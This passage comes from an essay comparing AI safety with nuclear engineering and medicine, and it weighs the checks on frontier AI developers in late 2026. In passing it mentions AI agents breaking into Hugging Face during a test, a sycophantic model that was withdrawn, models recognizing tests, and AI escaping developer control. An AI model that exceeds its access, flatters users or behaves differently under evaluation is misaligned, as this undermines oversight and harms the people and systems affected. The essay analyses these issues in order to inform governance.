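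Bates and Chadwick suspect another flaw in the original calculations, perhaps in how they represented materials under extreme pressure, and say the real reason may never be fully understood. The corrected story weakens the competence argument more than the popular one does, because the physicists made an error of about a factor of two and experts, including people at Los Alamos, then repeated a wrong explanation of it for decades. An AI developer who notices a failure could also mistake its cause, repair the wrong fault and wrongly believe the system is safe.

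Before the first atomic test in 1945, physicists at the same laboratory had correctly calculated that the explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. Theory can therefore protect people on a first try when it covers the danger, but nobody has a comparable theory for a superhuman AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor consider nuclear power a better analogy than nuclear weapons. Countries raced to build weapons but not reactors, because a reactor accident does most of its damage at home and turns the local public against the industry. This is a good reason to expect governments to restrain careless uses of AI in hospitals or power grids. It applies less to an AI that escapes its developer's control, since the damage might not stay in the country that caused it. Yudkowsky takes a different lesson from nuclear power, because the type of reactor at Chernobyl had a written safety theory behind it and ran for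 many reactor-years before one exploded.

Engineering is thus a more favorable comparison than medicine only for mature technologies, whose builders have a reliable theory and a long record of failures to learn from. Frontier AI developers have neither yet. Early jets and the first hydrogen bombs are fairer comparisons, and the builders of both discovered a serious error when the machine failed.

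### The checks on AI developers in late 2026

Medicine improved because specific pressures led doctors to notice and abandon harmful practices. Most of those pressures now exist in some form for AI, but several work only after something has gone wrong.

| Check | What exists for AI in late 2026 | When it can act |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled comparison | Developers rerun training and compare versions, mostly in private | Before harm, for faults that tests can reproduce |
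| Outside evaluators | Institutes and research groups test some models, largely on terms the companies set | Before harm, if a bad result can stop a release |
| Incident reporting | Companies publish accounts, and some laws require reports | After an accident or a near miss |
| Staff who speak out | Researchers warn publicly, with some legal protection | Before harm, if somebody with power acts |
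| Regulators | The EU can enforce its rules, and a US agency is investigating | Mostly after a release or an incident |
| Lawsuits and insurance | Injured people can sue | After harm |

AI developers' greatest advantage over doctors is in running controlled comparisons. But outsiders can rarely repeat a company's experiments, because they lack the training data, the computers and often the model. Public money supported the trials of radical mastectomy and heart drugs, and the researchers did not need a manufacturer's permission to publish. Nobody outside the companies can yet run such independent trials on the training of a frontier model.

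Evaluators have more independence but little power. Redwood Research and METR published a long analysis of the Hugging Face attack, but OpenAI decided which week of records they could see. CAST's safety board, by contrast, saw the results before anyone else and could recommend ending the trial. An equivalent board for AI would see a model's test results during training and have the authority to halt the training. Evaluators also need tests that models can't recognize, a scientific problem that independence alone won't solve.

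Incident reporting helped improve anesthesia a great deal. AI developers have already had some instructive near misses and have described them in unusual detail. But when disclosure is voluntary, the company decides what counts as an incident. The EU's AI Act requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and a California law signed in 2025 requires large developers to report critical ones to the state. The California law also protects certain employees who report a catastrophic danger. These rules should help with errors that people notice, but undiscovered flaws will still go unreported.

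Employees are the most likely to catch errors early, since they see problems before outsiders do. In medicine, insiders helped to end nearly every harmful practice. AI researchers have been more outspoken than medical insiders were, and some have given alarming estimates of the risk while still working at AI companies. But Semmelweis lost his post after embarrassing the head of his clinic, and an AI researcher with valuable shares in a company may hesitate to criticize it. A warning also helps only if somebody can act on it, and outsiders who can't examine the evidence may not know whether to believe the warning.

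Regulators gained some power during 2026. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an analysis by a security institute, notes that the European Commission's enforcement powers under the AI Act began on August 2, and expresses doubt that the law can close the gap between what models can do and how well safeguards work. The Commission can now demand information, evaluate a model and fine its maker. But the Act largely exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test in July, before the new powers began, so it is uncertain how much those powers would have helped.

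The US Federal Trade Commission has opened an inquiry into AI developers. The agency deals mainly with unfair and deceptive business practices. It can punish a company for misleading people about safety, which gives developers a reason to be honest, but it does not license models before companies build them.

Lawsuits and insurance are even weaker safeguards against a catastrophe. Insurers helped make anesthesia safer because they could count the deaths and adjust their premiums. Once damages exceed everything a company owns, a larger disaster costs it nothing extra. If society didn't survive the disaster, nobody could sue or file a claim.

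Competition affects all of these checks. It pushes companies to fix faults that customers notice, which is partly why OpenAI withdrew the flattering model so quickly. It gives them much less reason to fix faults that customers can't see, and may reward them for spending less time looking for those faults. BISI describes a difficult trade-off between reaching the market quickly and testing thoroughly. Narayanan and Kapoor found a similar problem in social media, where TikTok's success pushed its rivals to rely more on algorithmic recommendations while researchers were still arguing about the harm.

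The AI Futures Project has run war games about more powerful AI systems. In several of them, the simulated AI systems told the heads of their companies that they could not make the next generation safe without slowing down. The players acting as executives overruled them because slowing down would let a rival get ahead. A war game is weak evidence, since the players are not risking a real company or their own lives. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 are evidence that a company will slow down, but each lasted only about two weeks, and a rival can't gain much in that time.

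A company can more easily stop when its competitors have to stop too. The American drug law of 1962 applied to every manufacturer, so a firm that tested carefully was not at a disadvantage to one that skipped the tests. Neither the European Union nor the United States has a similar rule requiring frontier AI developers to prove that a model is safe before training it or using it internally.
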